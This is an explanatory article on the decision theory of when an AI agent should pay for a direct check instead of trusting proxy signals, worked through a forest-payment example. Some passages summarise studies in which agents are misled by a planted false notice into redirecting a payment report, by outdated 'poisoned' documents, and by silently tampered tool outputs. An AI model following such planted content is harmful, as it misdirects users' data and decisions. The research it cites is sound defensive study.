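# When an AI system should pay for a direct check instead of trusting its indirect signals

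## Proxy signals, direct checks and the choice between them

A proxy signal is an observation that stands in for a fact of interest and can be wrong about it. A satellite image stands in for the state of a field, a stored copy of a web page for the current page, and a software tool's output for the underlying records. Each can be checked more directly by walking the field, reloading the page or opening the records. Doing so takes money, time or somebody's attention, and deciding when a direct check is worth it is an old problem in decision theory. It has become a practical problem for AI agents, which are programs built on language models that carry out tasks through a series of actions. An agent acts on what its searches and tools return, and it often has some way of checking those results first.

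Sensors are the plainest example of an indirect signal. Ireland pays farmers subsidies that depend on what they do with their land. Its Department of Agriculture, Food and the Marine, in its *Update for participants in the Agri-Climate Rural Environment Scheme (ACRES)*, describes how it monitors 1.3 million parcels in 2026 with images from the EU's Sentinel satellites. Software uses the images to flag each parcel green, yellow or red. Red points to an error, such as a crop that differs from the one the farmer declared, or a road across land declared as a field. The department's guide, *Area Monitoring System (AMS)* (2021), explains why a flag may not match what is on the land. Clouds block the optical images, and radar, which passes through cloud, has trouble detecting mowing because mown grass is still vegetation.

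An AI system usually uses a retrieved document as a signal of how things stand now. Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026), in *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, put test pages online, asked AI search services about them, and then changed the pages. The services of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI could keep answering from stored copies for 30 minutes to a day or more, and the answers did not show how old the copies were. Even a fresh, accurate copy can mislead if the document itself is out of date. For example, a 2023 guide to American law would have been correct to state that courts defer to federal agencies under the *Chevron* doctrine, but the Supreme Court overruled that doctrine in 2024. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, collected 317 such reversals from medicine, law, software and platform policy, and found that a single outdated document often changed a language model's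 answer from right to wrong.

A tool output is what a program returns when the agent calls it, such as an account balance, a list of files or a test report. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, tampered with such outputs. In one condition, the call succeeded with no error message and the result had the right format, but a number was off by 20 to 60 percent or an item was missing from a list. The fault occurred once per task, and later calls worked normally.

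A *direct check* is an observation that takes more resources than a proxy signal but is closer to the fact itself, and that the agent can choose to make or request. For the Irish parcel, it is an inspector's visit; for the web page, a fresh load from the original site; and for the tool output, a look at the data the tool draws on. *When Tools Silently Lie* (2026) bases its whole test on the last of these. A data-analysis agent receives a corrupted result, but the underlying table is intact and the agent can inspect it.

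To measure how often a proxy signal is wrong, one compares it with *reference data*, the best available record of the truth. For a satellite map, these may come from field surveys at a sample of locations. Ahmed and colleagues took theirs from dated official sources, and Kraishan could compare each corrupted value with the one the tool would otherwise have returned. Reference data are used to measure how a signal performs over many cases, whereas a direct check settles one case in time to act on it. The same field visit can serve both purposes.

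*Escalation* means handing a decision, or a request for a direct check, to a person or a more capable system. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) study a simple form in which a language model makes a prediction, such as whether a lender will approve a loan application, and then either acts on it or passes the case to a human. The recipient can also be another AI agent. In *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026), a junior agent hands its task to a senior one that is more capable but still makes mistakes. Ireland's monitoring escalates when a red flag brings in an inspector. A research agent with two conflicting legal texts could ask a lawyer about the conflict, and an agent that gets an implausible balance from a banking tool could ask the account holder. Escalations and direct checks overlap, since software has to ask a person to walk a field. An agent still makes the decision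 after requesting a photograph, but hands it over if it forwards the whole file.

### Directness is a matter of degree

A check is "direct" here if it is closer to the fact than the signal already available. A minister's answer on the website of the Oireachtas (2023), the Irish parliament, describes one farmer's case. The satellite system issued a notification about a possible breach on 14 September 2023. A week later, the department received a reply with a photograph of the land. The photograph did not settle the matter, so the department completed a field visit on 6 October. The photograph was a direct check relative to the satellite notification but a proxy relative to the visit.

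A field visit can also be wrong. An inspector can misjudge a boundary, mistake one young crop for another or arrive after the evidence has gone. *Land Cover and Change Map Accuracy Assessment and Area Estimation Good Practices* (Tyukavina, Stehman and colleagues, 2025), a protocol for testing satellite maps, avoids the popular term "ground truth" partly because reference data, including field surveys, always contain errors. It describes what a reference label records as the "best practical determination of ground condition".

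An imperfect check can still be worth its cost. The textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, in its section *The Value of Information and Control*, gives the example of an agent that must decide whether to call the fire department. The agent hears a report that people are leaving a building, and it can check for smoke at a cost of 20 units. Smoke is imperfect evidence of fire, but the best policy in the example is still to check whenever a report comes in, because the agent can then adjust what it does next. The textbook treats checking for smoke as an action like any other, with a cost and consequences for later choices.

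### The forest-payment example

As a running example, suppose an agent must decide whether to pay a landowner for keeping a parcel of forest standing. Across the programme, owners have cleared 10% of the parcels. A satellite classifier, a program that sorts images into forest and non-forest, flags parcels that look cleared. Its *sensitivity* is 0.8, meaning that it flags 80% of the cleared parcels. Its *false alarm rate* is 0.05, meaning that it also flags 5% of the intact ones. Paying for a cleared parcel loses 10,000 euros. Refusing payment for an intact one loses 4,000 euros, through effects such as appeals and honest owners dropping out. A field visit costs 400 euros, and we assume for now that the inspector is always right.

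These figures are fictitious, but such programmes exist. *Redesigning payments for ecosystem services to increase cost-effectiveness* (Izquierdo-Tort, Jayachandran and Saavedra, 2024) reports a trial in southern Mexico in which landowners received money after a year if their enrolled forest was still there. Compliance was judged from satellite images, with "in-person verification" where needed. Of the 32 owners who enrolled under the standard contract, two cleared some of the enrolled forest. Under a stricter contract, which covered all of an owner's forest, eight of 30 did. The 10% clearing rate used here lies between those two rates. The euro amounts are much higher than in the trial, where an owner who complied with the standard contract received about 10,400 pesos (some 520 US dollars) on average. With payments that small, a 400-euro visit would be hard to justify for almost any owner.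 Much larger payments may also come to depend on satellite images. The Tropical Forest Forever Facility would use them to verify payments to whole countries per hectare of standing forest, according to SWP's *The Tropical Forest Forever Facility and Its Role in International Forest Finance*.

Before any image arrives, the agent's probability that a given parcel is cleared is 10%. This is the *prior*. The probability after the signal is the *posterior*, and Bayes' rule leads from one to the other. It is easiest to see with 1,000 parcels:

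| | Cleared | Intact | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 45 | 125 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 855 | 875 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Of the 125 flagged parcels, 80 are cleared, which is 64%. Of the 875 without a flag, 20 are cleared, or about 2.3%. Bayes' rule does the same division with probabilities in place of counts. Reading the vertical bar as "given":

P(cleared | flag) = P(flag | cleared) × P(cleared) / P(flag)

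= (0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.9) = 0.08 / 0.125 = 0.64

P(cleared | no flag) = (0.2 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.95 × 0.9) = 0.02 / 0.875 ≈ 0.023

When the agent sees a flag, it needs to know how often flagged parcels turn out to be cleared, which is 64% of the time. People often confuse this figure with the 80% of cleared parcels that get flagged. The share of flags that are right also depends on the prior. In a region where owners have cleared only 1% of parcels, the same classifier with the same error rates produces flags that are right about 14% of the time, because false alarms from the many intact parcels outnumber the few true flags.

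### Checking too little and checking too much

Without visits, the agent would lose less by refusing all 125 flagged parcels than by paying for them all. Refusing loses 180,000 euros on the 45 intact parcels, while paying loses 800,000 on the 80 cleared ones. But visiting all 125 would cost only 50,000 and would spare the 45 owners a wrongful refusal, so an agent that refuses on the flag alone is checking too little.

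If the agent instead orders a visit for every parcel, the 875 visits to parcels without a flag cost 350,000 euros. They uncover 20 cleared parcels, for which the agent would otherwise have paid out 200,000 euros. The agent is checking too much, because these visits cost more than the mistakes they prevent.

AI agents can check too little or too much. Sheng, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *When Agents Overtrust Environmental Evidence*, illustrate the first failure with an agent whose user asks it to upload a payment report to a particular address on a server. The agent comes across a notice that the address is out of use and that it should send the report to a newer one. The notice is false and the old address still works, but the agent sends the report to the new one. In their tests a way to check was always available, yet agents ended up on the false path in 3,206 of 3,850 runs. The researchers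 designed the cases to mislead, and refined them with feedback from earlier ones, so this is not an estimate of how often agents go wrong in ordinary work. It does show that agents can fail to use a check properly even when one is available. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju point out that an agent that always escalates to a human also fails, because it saves no human work, and saving work was the reason for having the agent.

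It is harder to judge whether a single check was a mistake than whether a policy of checking was. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), on the moderation of online content, sorts outcomes into four types: the system trusts a correct judgement, trusts a wrong one, sends a wrong one to a human reviewer, or sends a correct one. It counts the last as an unnecessary review cost. That is a sound way to assess a policy over thousands of cases. But nobody knew beforehand which reviews would be unnecessary, and a visit that finds the forest just as the satellite indicated may still have been the right decision given what the agent knew at the time.

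### Three questions to keep apart

The value of a check can be calculated from the probabilities and costs, and the comparisons above are rough versions of that calculation. This value is usually called the value of information, meaning the expected gain from being able to choose after an observation instead of before it.

The calculation assumes that the agent has the right values for the classifier's detection rate (0.8), its false alarm rate (0.05) and the share of parcels that are cleared (10%). Suppose the programme expands into a cloudier region, where the classifier catches only half of the cleared parcels and everything else stays the same. The chance that an unflagged parcel is cleared rises from 2.3% to 5.5%. Out of 1,000 parcels, 905 now carry no flag. Visiting them all costs 362,000 euros and prevents 50 wrong payments worth 500,000 euros, so visits that weren't worth the money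 before now are. An agent that still uses 0.8 will order none of them, and it can't detect its error from the absence of a flag, which looks the same in both regions.

An agent could have every number right and still act badly on them, so only experiments can show whether it chooses well. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gave eight language models a simple statistical forecast for each case, along with how often such forecasts are right, and let them act or escalate. They then estimated the forecast accuracy at which each model escalated half of the time. This was about 53% for GPT-5-mini and about 91% for the smaller GPT-5-nano. Neither threshold is wrong in itself, because the prompts in this comparison didn't include how bad a wrong action or an escalation would be. But only one threshold is best once both are specified, so the two models' thresholds cannot both be right for the same job.

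## How to calculate what a direct check is worth

A direct check helps by preventing wrong decisions, so its value depends on how often it would change what the agent does and how much each change would improve the outcome. The agent has to estimate both before running the check. The definitions below come from Raiffa and Schlaifer's *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961).

### A check that is always right

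Suppose first that the check always reveals the truth. Its value before cost is the *expected value of perfect information*, or EVPI:

EVPI = minₐ Σₛ P(s) L(a, s) − Σₛ P(s) minₐ L(a, s)

Here a is an action (pay or refuse) and s is a possible state of the parcel (cleared or intact). P(s) is the probability the agent gives that state after any signal it already has, and L(a, s) is the loss from taking action a in state s. Σₛ means "add up over all states", and minₐ means "take the action with the smallest loss". The first term is the expected loss if the agent must choose an action now, and the second is the expected loss if it learns the state first. Raiffa and Schlaifer write the formula with gains instead of losses, so "smallest" becomes "largest", but the result is the same.

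In the forest example, the second term is zero because the right action loses nothing in either state, so the EVPI equals the expected loss of the best action available now. After a flag, the best action is to refuse. There is a 36% chance that the parcel is intact, so refusing loses 0.36 × 4,000 = 1,440 euros on average, and a visit is worth that much before subtracting its cost. The visit costs 400 euros, so the net gain is 1,040 euros. Without a flag, paying loses about 229 euros on average and refusing loses about 3,909, so the agent would pay. A visit is then worth about 229 euros, and buying one for 400 euros would lose about 171 euros on average.

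These are averages, and most visits change nothing. Of 100 visits to flagged parcels, about 64 confirm the clearing and save nothing, while the other 36 save 4,000 euros each. The calculation also treats each euro as equally important, however large the total loss. If a loss could ruin the programme, the agent can still use Raiffa and Schlaifer's method, but it has to replace euros with utilities.

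The EVPI is useful even when no perfect check exists, because no check of the same fact can be worth more. In the fire example in *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, an agent that relies on reports of people leaving the building could instead install a relay to hear the alarm directly. Perfect information about the alarm would be worth 16.3 units, so a relay costing 20 units is not worth buying, however reliable it is.

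### A check that can be wrong

For an imperfect check, the agent has to go through the possible results one by one. Raiffa and Schlaifer call the value of such a check the *expected value of sample information*, or EVSI. If r is a result of the check, P(r) its probability and P(s | r) the probability of state s given that result, then

EVSI = minₐ Σₛ P(s) L(a, s) − Σᵣ P(r) minₐ Σₛ P(s | r) L(a, s)

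The first term is the same as before. For the second, the agent updates its probabilities for each possible result, picks the best action given that result, and averages the remaining losses. Subtracting the cost of the check gives the *expected net gain of sampling*, and the agent should check if this is positive.

Suppose the agent can send a drone over a flagged parcel. The drone reports clearing on 90% of cleared parcels and, by mistake, on 10% of intact ones. Suppose also that its errors are independent of the satellite's, so among cleared parcels, and likewise among intact ones, the drone is equally accurate whether the satellite was right or wrong.

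| Drone result | Probability of result | Chance the parcel is cleared | Best action | Contribution to expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Cleared" | 0.64 × 0.9 + 0.36 × 0.1 = 0.612 | 94% | Refuse | 0.036 × 4,000 = 144 |
| "Intact" | 0.64 × 0.1 + 0.36 × 0.9 = 0.388 | 16% | Pay | 0.064 × 10,000 = 640 |

The expected loss falls from 1,440 to 144 + 640 = 784 euros, so the drone pass is worth 656 euros before its cost. If the agent can make only one check, it should still send the inspector, because a visit gains 1,040 euros after its cost, more than the drone pass would gain even if it were free.

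Much of that 656 euros depends on the independence assumption. The satellite may have flagged an intact parcel because of something visible from any height, such as trees that have lost their leaves in a drought. If such features raise the drone's false alarm rate on intact flagged parcels from 10% to 50%, the value of the pass drops to 80 euros.

The same formula gives the value of the satellite flag. Without the flag or a visit, the agent would pay for every parcel and lose 1,000 euros on average. If it follows the flag, it loses 380 euros, so the flag is worth 620 euros per parcel.

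### Uncertainty that does not affect the decision

Free information never makes an agent worse off if the agent can ignore it (Good's theorem). But the information has zero value whenever the agent would take the same action after every possible result.

Suppose the agent sends the drone over an *unflagged* parcel. If the drone reports clearing, the probability that the parcel is cleared rises from 2.3% to 17%. The agent should still pay, because paying is the better action as long as that probability is below 4,000 / (4,000 + 10,000), or about 28.6%. If the drone reports intact forest, the agent should also pay. The pass is worth nothing because neither result changes the agent's decision.

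A measure of information gain gives a different answer. The usual one is *entropy*, which Claude Shannon introduced for the study of communication. It measures uncertainty in bits, so a fair coin toss has one bit and a certain outcome has none. An unflagged parcel has 0.157 bits of uncertainty about clearing. The drone pass reduces this by about a third, to 0.102 on average, without improving the decision. If the programme's rules oblige the agent to refuse every flagged parcel whatever an inspector finds, a visit removes all the uncertainty but is worth nothing for the payment decision.

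Entropy doesn't account for the consequences of being wrong, as Ronald Howard objected in his 1966 paper *Information Value Theory* (reprinted in Howard and Matheson, 1984, *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis*). He points out that if losing everything on the stock market and having whale steak for supper are equally probable, learning that either has happened carries the same amount of information in Shannon's sense. In the forest example, entropy is highest when the probability of clearing is 50%, and a visit is then worth 2,000 euros. But a visit is worth the most, 2,857 euros, when the probability is 28.6%. The agent is less uncertain about the forest at that point, but it has no preference between paying and refusing.

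Howard's example is a company bidding for a contract. It doesn't know what the work will cost (anything from 0 to 1, all equally likely) or what the lowest rival bid will be (anything from 0 to 2, all equally likely). Its best bid is 1.25, for an expected profit of 27/96. Learning its own cost would add only 1/96 to that profit, while learning the rival bid would add 27/96. The rival bid has only twice the range of the cost but is worth 27 times as much to know, because the company can use it to decide whether it wins and at what price. Learning both adds 29/96, more than the two separate values combined. An agent that values each open question separately can therefore underestimate the gain from answering them together.

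### The escalation threshold

When the check is a referral to somebody who will get the answer right, the calculation reduces to a single comparison. Let p be the probability that the agent's intended action is right, w the cost of a wrong action and c the cost of escalating. Acting costs (1 − p) × w on average, and escalating costs c. Escalation is cheaper when (1 − p) × w is greater than c, which is the same as

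p < 1 − c / w

If an error is four times as bad as an escalation, the agent should escalate whenever it is less than 75% likely to be right. If an error is ten times as bad, the threshold is 90%, and at fifty times it is 98%.

The forest agent has two thresholds because its two possible errors have different costs. When it intends to refuse payment, an error costs 4,000 euros, so the threshold is 1 − 400 / 4,000 = 90%. After a flag, refusal has only a 64% chance of being right, so the agent should order a visit. When it intends to pay, an error costs 10,000 euros, so the threshold is 96%. Without a flag, payment has a 97.7% chance of being right, so the agent should pay without a visit. A visit is therefore worth its cost when the probability that the forest was cleared is between 4% and 90%.

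Chow (1970) derived this rule in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* for pattern-recognition systems that can "reject" an input instead of assigning it to a class. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* credits Chow with the cost-based version, in which the system rejects an input when the expected loss of classifying it exceeds the cost of rejecting it. If every error costs 1 and a rejection costs t, the system rejects an input when its most probable class has a probability below 1 − t. This is the formula above with c / w written as t.

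The rule needs several assumptions, and each can fail in practice:

- The agent's confidence is calibrated. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that 1 − c / w is then the only threshold that minimises expected cost. They also prove that a constant bias raises the cost, and that a larger bias raises it further. An agent that overstates its chance of being right by ten percentage points behaves as if its threshold were ten points lower. With a true threshold of 90%, it would refuse a parcel on which it is 85% likely to be right, for an expected loss of 600 euros, when a visit costs 400.
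- The person who receives the case is always right. In DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's model this holds by definition, because the human's own preference is the correct answer. If the recipient is wrong with probability q, and all errors cost the same, the threshold falls to 1 − q − c / w.
- The costs are fixed. But a reviewer with a long queue takes longer to answer, so each further escalation can cost more than the last.
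- The choice is between acting now and escalating now. If the agent could make a cheaper check first, it has to compare that option too.

An agent can also need more than one threshold when its probability estimates are poor. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best balance between errors and rejections when the estimated probabilities are wrong, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. In tests on remote-sensing images from several sensors, the separate thresholds did better. The forest agent, by contrast, would need its two thresholds even with perfect probabilities, because one of its two errors is worse than the other.

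### When a little information is worth nothing

A slightly informative check is often worth nothing. Suppose a drone that is equally accurate on cleared and intact parcels flies over a flagged parcel. The check's value is zero from 50% accuracy, which is no better than a coin toss, up to about 81.6%. In that range the agent refuses whatever the drone reports, because even a report of intact forest leaves the probability of clearing above 28.6%. Beyond 81.6%, each percentage point of accuracy adds about 78 euros, which gives the 656 euros found earlier for a drone with 90% accuracy.

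The economists Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz published a general result of this kind in 1984. Chade and Schlee (2001), in *Another Look at the Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information*, restate it and examine its conditions. Let t be the amount of information, with t = 0 for a check whose results have nothing to do with the truth. The theorem gives conditions under which the first small increase in t adds nothing, so that the slope of the value at t = 0 is zero:

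- There are finitely many states and finitely many possible results.
- The probability of each result in each state changes smoothly as t rises from zero.
- As t shrinks to zero, the best action after every result approaches one and the same action, the one the agent would take with no information.

At t = 0 the agent takes the same action, a₀, after every result. A small increase in t makes some results more probable and others less so. If the agent keeps taking a₀, this shift doesn't change its expected payoff, because the probabilities of the results in each state still add up to 1. The agent may also adjust its action slightly, but a₀ was already the best action, and a small adjustment near a maximum barely changes the payoff.

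If a little information is worth nothing but more of it is worth something, then over some range each addition must be worth more than the last. Economists call this a *nonconcavity*. Chade and Schlee note that demand for information then jumps as its price changes, and nobody buys small quantities. An agent that considers weak checks one at a time can therefore reject each of them, even when several together would be worth buying. For example, a single drone pass with 80% accuracy over a flagged parcel is worth nothing, but two such passes with independent errors are worth about 666 euros together, because two reports of intact forest are enough to justify payment.

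The theorem can fail when the agent starts out indifferent between two actions, because the slightest evidence is then enough to decide between them. It can also fail when a check that provides very little information on average has a possible result that settles the question. For example, a drone might get a clear view that reveals the truth on one flight in a hundred, and see only cloud on the rest. A flight over a flagged parcel is then worth 1% of 1,440 euros, or 14.40 euros, though it removes less than 0.01 bits of uncertainty on average. The 80% drone is worth nothing, even though it removes about 27 times as much uncertainty.

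The result depends on how "a little" information is measured. Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, measures it by how far the check is expected to move the agent's probabilities, for instance by the expected fall in entropy. Whitmeyer proves that even a small amount of information always has positive value if the agent can pick the most useful check of each size, but is almost always worthless if the agent gets the least useful one. Real agents rarely get to design their own checks, so worthless small checks are a practical concern, and a reason to prefer a check that sometimes settles the question over one that always nudges the probabilities a little.

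### Finding worthless checks without numbers

Some checks can be ruled out from the structure of the problem alone. An *influence diagram* is a drawing with nodes for uncertain facts, decisions and payoffs, and arrows for the links between them. An arrow into a decision means that the agent knows that fact when it decides. In a *causal* influence diagram, as *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) defines it, every arrow stands for a causal relationship. *Agent Incentives* (2021) proves a criterion for whether learning a fact X can have value in such a diagram. It covers a single decision, and facts that the decision does not itself influence:

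1. Draw an arrow from X to the decision, as if the agent could observe X.
2. Keep only the payoffs that the decision can affect.
3. Treat the decision, and everything else the agent observes, as known.
4. Look for a path that still carries information between X and one of those payoffs.

A path through a chain of causes or a common cause stops carrying information once the agent knows the middle node, but a path through a common effect carries information only once the agent knows that effect or something it causes.

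In the forest diagram, clearing influences the satellite flag, the drone result and the loss from the payment decision. Before an inspector visits, the path from the drone result through clearing to the loss is open because the agent doesn't know whether the parcel is cleared, so the drone can have value. After a visit by an inspector who is always right, the agent knows whether the parcel is cleared. This blocks the path, and the drone adds nothing. Similarly, an agent that has just loaded a live web page gains nothing from a stored copy if it only needs the page's current content.

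The criterion is *sound*, meaning that a check that fails it is worthless whatever the probabilities and costs. It is also *complete*, meaning that for any check that passes, some probabilities and costs would make it valuable, though they may not be the actual ones. In the example, the 80% drone passes but is still worth nothing. *Agent Incentives* acknowledges that the method cannot compare the strength of different incentives and requires knowing the causal relationships. An agent can best use the criterion to discard pointless checks before estimating any numbers.

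### When the probabilities and costs are uncertain

An agent rarely knows its probabilities and costs. The 4,000 euros for a wrongful refusal, for example, includes a guess about how many honest owners will leave the programme. Raiffa and Schlaifer argue that a decision made without explicit numbers depends on the same quantities but leaves them to "unaided intuition". They recommend formal analysis only for the parts of a problem where it seems likely to be worth the effort. They also point out that losses relative to the best action are often easier to estimate than total profits. A firm deciding how much stock to order may struggle to say what share of its purchasing and accounting costs belongs to one order, but it can leave those costs out if they are the same for any quantity.

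A more practical reply is to work out how wrong each number would have to be to change the decision. The table shows this for the forest example, with one figure changed at a time.

| Figure | Assumed value | A visit after a flag pays if the figure is | A visit without a flag pays if the figure is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of parcels cleared | 10% | between 0.3% and 36% | above 16.5%* |
| Satellite's sensitivity | 80% | above 2% | below 64% |
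| Satellite's false alarm rate | 5% | above 1% | above 47% |
| Loss from a wrongful payment | €10,000 | above €625 | above €17,500 |
| Loss from a wrongful refusal | €4,000 | above €1,111 | (no value is enough) |
| Cost of a visit | €400 | below €1,440 | below €229 |

*Up to the point where clearing is so common that the agent would refuse without a visit.

Visiting flagged parcels would still be worthwhile even if the guess about wrongful refusals were more than three times too high. A change in the figures can also alter what the agent would do without a visit and still leave the visit worthwhile. For example, if only 1% of parcels are cleared, the agent should pay without a visit even after a flag, but a visit is still worth 1,391 euros.

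The decision to skip unflagged parcels is much less robust, especially if several figures are wrong at once. It would stay the same if the clearing rate were 13% instead of 10%, or if the sensitivity were 70% instead of 80%. If both were true, a visit would be worth about 451 euros, which is more than it costs.

A visit is also worth less if inspectors make mistakes. Suppose they misjudge 5% of cleared parcels and 5% of intact ones. A visit to a flagged parcel is then worth 1,048 euros instead of 1,440, still well above its cost. The value of visiting an unflagged parcel falls from 229 euros to 22, because most reports of clearing there would now be wrong.

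An agent can also calculate the value of knowing one of its own figures more accurately. Suppose it thinks the satellite's sensitivity is equally likely to be 80% or, because of cloud, 50%. For 1,000 parcels, skipping the unflagged ones then loses 350,000 euros on average, and visiting them all costs 356,000, so the agent should skip them. If it knew the sensitivity, it would skip them at 80%, losing 200,000 euros, and visit them at 50%, spending 362,000, for an average of 281,000. Knowing the sensitivity is therefore worth 69,000 euros per 1,000 parcels, enough to pay for 172 field visits. The value calculated for a single visit leaves out this benefit, because it counts only what the visit does for that parcel and not what the agent learns about the satellite.

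## Whether free information can be worth refusing

The usual reason to skip a check is that it isn't free. In the standard theory of rational choice, an agent that maximises expected utility never expects to do worse by looking at free evidence before it chooses, so it has nothing to gain by refusing a free check. The statistician I. J. Good published a short proof of this in *On the Principle of Total Evidence* (1967), answering A. J. Ayer's question of why anyone should bother to make new observations.

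Others had the result before Good. Pettigrew (2024), in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, credits Janina Hosiasson with a 1931 proof. *Weight or the Value of Knowledge* (Ramsey, 1990), a note published 60 years after Ramsey's death, contains a precursor. Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld (2008) cite a version in Raiffa and Schlaifer's book.

### The theorem and its premises

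Let U(a, s) be the utility of action a in state s, and P(s, r) the probability that the state is s and the observation has result r. An agent that chooses now can expect

maxₐ Σᵣ Σₛ P(s, r) U(a, s)

and an agent that looks first can expect

Σᵣ maxₐ Σₛ P(s, r) U(a, s)

An agent that chooses now has to pick one action for all results, and the best such action is a\*. An agent that looks first can still take a\* after any result, so whatever it picks does at least as well as a\* given that result. Summing over the results shows that the second expression is at least as large as the first. Their difference is the value of the check before subtracting its cost, as in the previous section.

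The theorem is about expected utility, so true evidence can still lead to a worse outcome. In one of Pettigrew's examples, sun, wind and rain are equally probable. Staying in is worth 8 units of utility, and going out is worth 14 in sun, 6 in wind and 1 in rain. Going out averages 7, so an uninformed person stays in. Someone who learns that it isn't raining goes out, for an average of 10, but gets 6 instead of 8 if the day turns out windy. Finding out whether it is raining still raises expected utility from 8 to about 9.3, because the gain on sunny days outweighs the loss on windy ones.

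The proof relies on several premises:

- The agent ranks actions by expected utility, with a single probability for each state.
- It updates by Bayes' rule, and is certain beforehand that it will.
- What it learns is true, and the things it might learn form a *partition*, meaning that exactly one of them is true in any possible situation.
- Looking costs nothing and does not alter the facts on which the decision depends.
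- Nobody reacts to the fact that the agent looked.

Each of these can fail, and then it can make sense to refuse free evidence.

### Aversion to risk

Expected utility theory allows an agent to be cautious about money, because a second thousand dollars may be worth less to it than the first, but not to give extra weight to the worst outcomes as such. The philosopher Lara Buchak defends a theory that permits this extra weight. To value a gamble, the agent starts with the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement in turn, weighted by r(p) instead of p. Here p is the probability of getting at least that much, and r describes the agent's attitude to risk. If r(p) = p², a 50% chance of an improvement gets a weight of only 25%.

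Campbell-Moore and Salow (2019), in *Avoiding Risk and Avoiding Evidence*, use this theory in a version of a puzzle by the economist Maurice Allais. An agent holds one of 100 lottery tickets, without knowing which, and must choose between two sets of prizes:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Risky | $0 | $2,000 | $1,000 |

Suppose every dollar is equally useful to the agent, and r(p) = p². Safe is worth $1,000. Risky is worth 0.99² × $1,000 + 0.10² × $1,000 = $990.10, so the agent prefers Safe. Someone then offers to reveal, for free, whether the ticket is one of the first 11. If it isn't, the two options pay the same. If it is, Risky is worth (10/11)² × $2,000, about $1,653, and the agent switches to it. Looking first therefore gives the agent the same prizes as choosing Risky now, which it values at $990.10, less than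 the $1,000 for Safe. It should refuse the information, and would pay up to $9.90 to avoid it.

The conflict comes from the decision theory, which ranks the two options one way before the agent learns about its ticket and the other way afterwards. The evidence is true, free and relevant, and the agent makes no miscalculation. In *Instrumental rationality, epistemic rationality, and evidence-gathering* (2010), Buchak attributes such cases to the risk of misleading evidence. Here the information costs the agent $1,000 if it holds ticket 1 and earns it $1,000 if it holds any of tickets 2 to 11. A sufficiently cautious agent would refuse those odds, although an expected-utility maximiser would always accept them.

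One argument that this kind of caution is irrational is that other people can exploit an agent that pays for ignorance. Ahmed and Salow set out some replies in *Don't Look Now*. Few people know an agent's preferences well enough to exploit them, and the agent isn't really giving up a chance to look and then take Safe, because it knows it would switch. Expected utility theory also has odd consequences. Under it, someone who values each extra dollar less than the last and always turns down an even chance of winning $110 or losing $100 must also turn down an even chance of losing $1,000 or winning any amount, however large.

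The agent could also resolve to take Safe whatever it learns. It would then lose nothing by looking, but it would gain nothing either.

In another defence, Buchak suggested that refusing evidence may serve an agent's goals and still be a bad way to pursue the truth. Campbell-Moore and Salow argue that this fails, because an agent that pursues accurate beliefs with the same caution can also do better by avoiding evidence. If they are right, anyone who accepts Buchak's kind of caution must accept that refusing free evidence can be reasonable even for someone who only wants the truth.

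### Probabilities without a single value

When an agent has no good reason to settle on one probability, some theories represent its uncertainty by a set of probabilities. Under a rule called *Γ-maximin*, the agent finds each option's lowest expected value across the set and picks the option whose lowest value is highest.

Suppose an agent judges a bet by its lowest expected value across all the probabilities it considers possible. It can pay 4 euros for a bet that pays 10 if a fair coin has landed heads. The bet is worth 1 euro on average, so the agent wants it. Somebody has also tossed a second coin, whose chance of heads could be anything from 0 to 1, and offers to reveal whether the two coins match. If they match, the probability that the fair coin landed heads equals the second coin's chance of heads. If they don't, it equals the second coin's chance of tails. Either way, that probability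 could be anything from 0 to 1, so the bet's lowest expected value becomes a loss of 4 euros and the agent declines it. The agent knows this in advance, so it prefers not to find out whether the coins match.

This widening of the range of probabilities is called *dilation*. Grünwald and Halpern, in *When Ignorance is Bliss*, argue that an agent with a set of probabilities is sometimes better off ignoring even relevant information, and show that doing so avoids dilation. Bradley and Steele, in *Can free evidence be bad?* (2016), prefer decision theories that permit an agent to avoid free evidence over those that require the agent to avoid it. For example, if a rule allows any option that is best under at least one probability in the set, the agent may still take the bet after learning whether the coins match. Γ-maximin seems to be at fault in this example, because it makes the agent abandon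 a good bet after learning something that gives it no reason to expect tails.

### Agents that may mishandle what they learn

*Rational Aversion to Information*, by Neth, drops the premise that the agent is certain it will update by Bayes' rule. Neth argues that there are good reasons to be uncertain about this, and that an agent with this uncertainty can be rationally required to reject free, relevant information.

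In the forest example, a drone pass over an unflagged parcel was worth nothing, because the agent should pay regardless of what the drone reports. But suppose the agent might overreact to a report of clearing and refuse payment. The drone reports clearing on about 12% of unflagged parcels, and most of these reports are false alarms. Refusing payment whenever the drone reports clearing would raise the average loss by about 185 euros per unflagged parcel. If the agent thinks it has a one-in-ten chance of overreacting this way, it should expect even a free pass to raise its loss by about 18.50 euros per parcel.

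Pettigrew cites a 1976 proof by Peter M. Brown that, when evidence is true and forms a partition, no available response to it has a higher expected utility than following Bayes' rule. But an agent that can't rely on itself to follow the rule may still be right to refuse the evidence.

The theorem doesn't require the agent to become certain of anything. A glimpse in poor light may raise the probability that a cloth is green without making it certain. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey devised an updating rule for such cases, and Graves, in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, extends Good's argument to agents that follow Jeffrey's rule.

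### Evidence whose limits the agent cannot recognise

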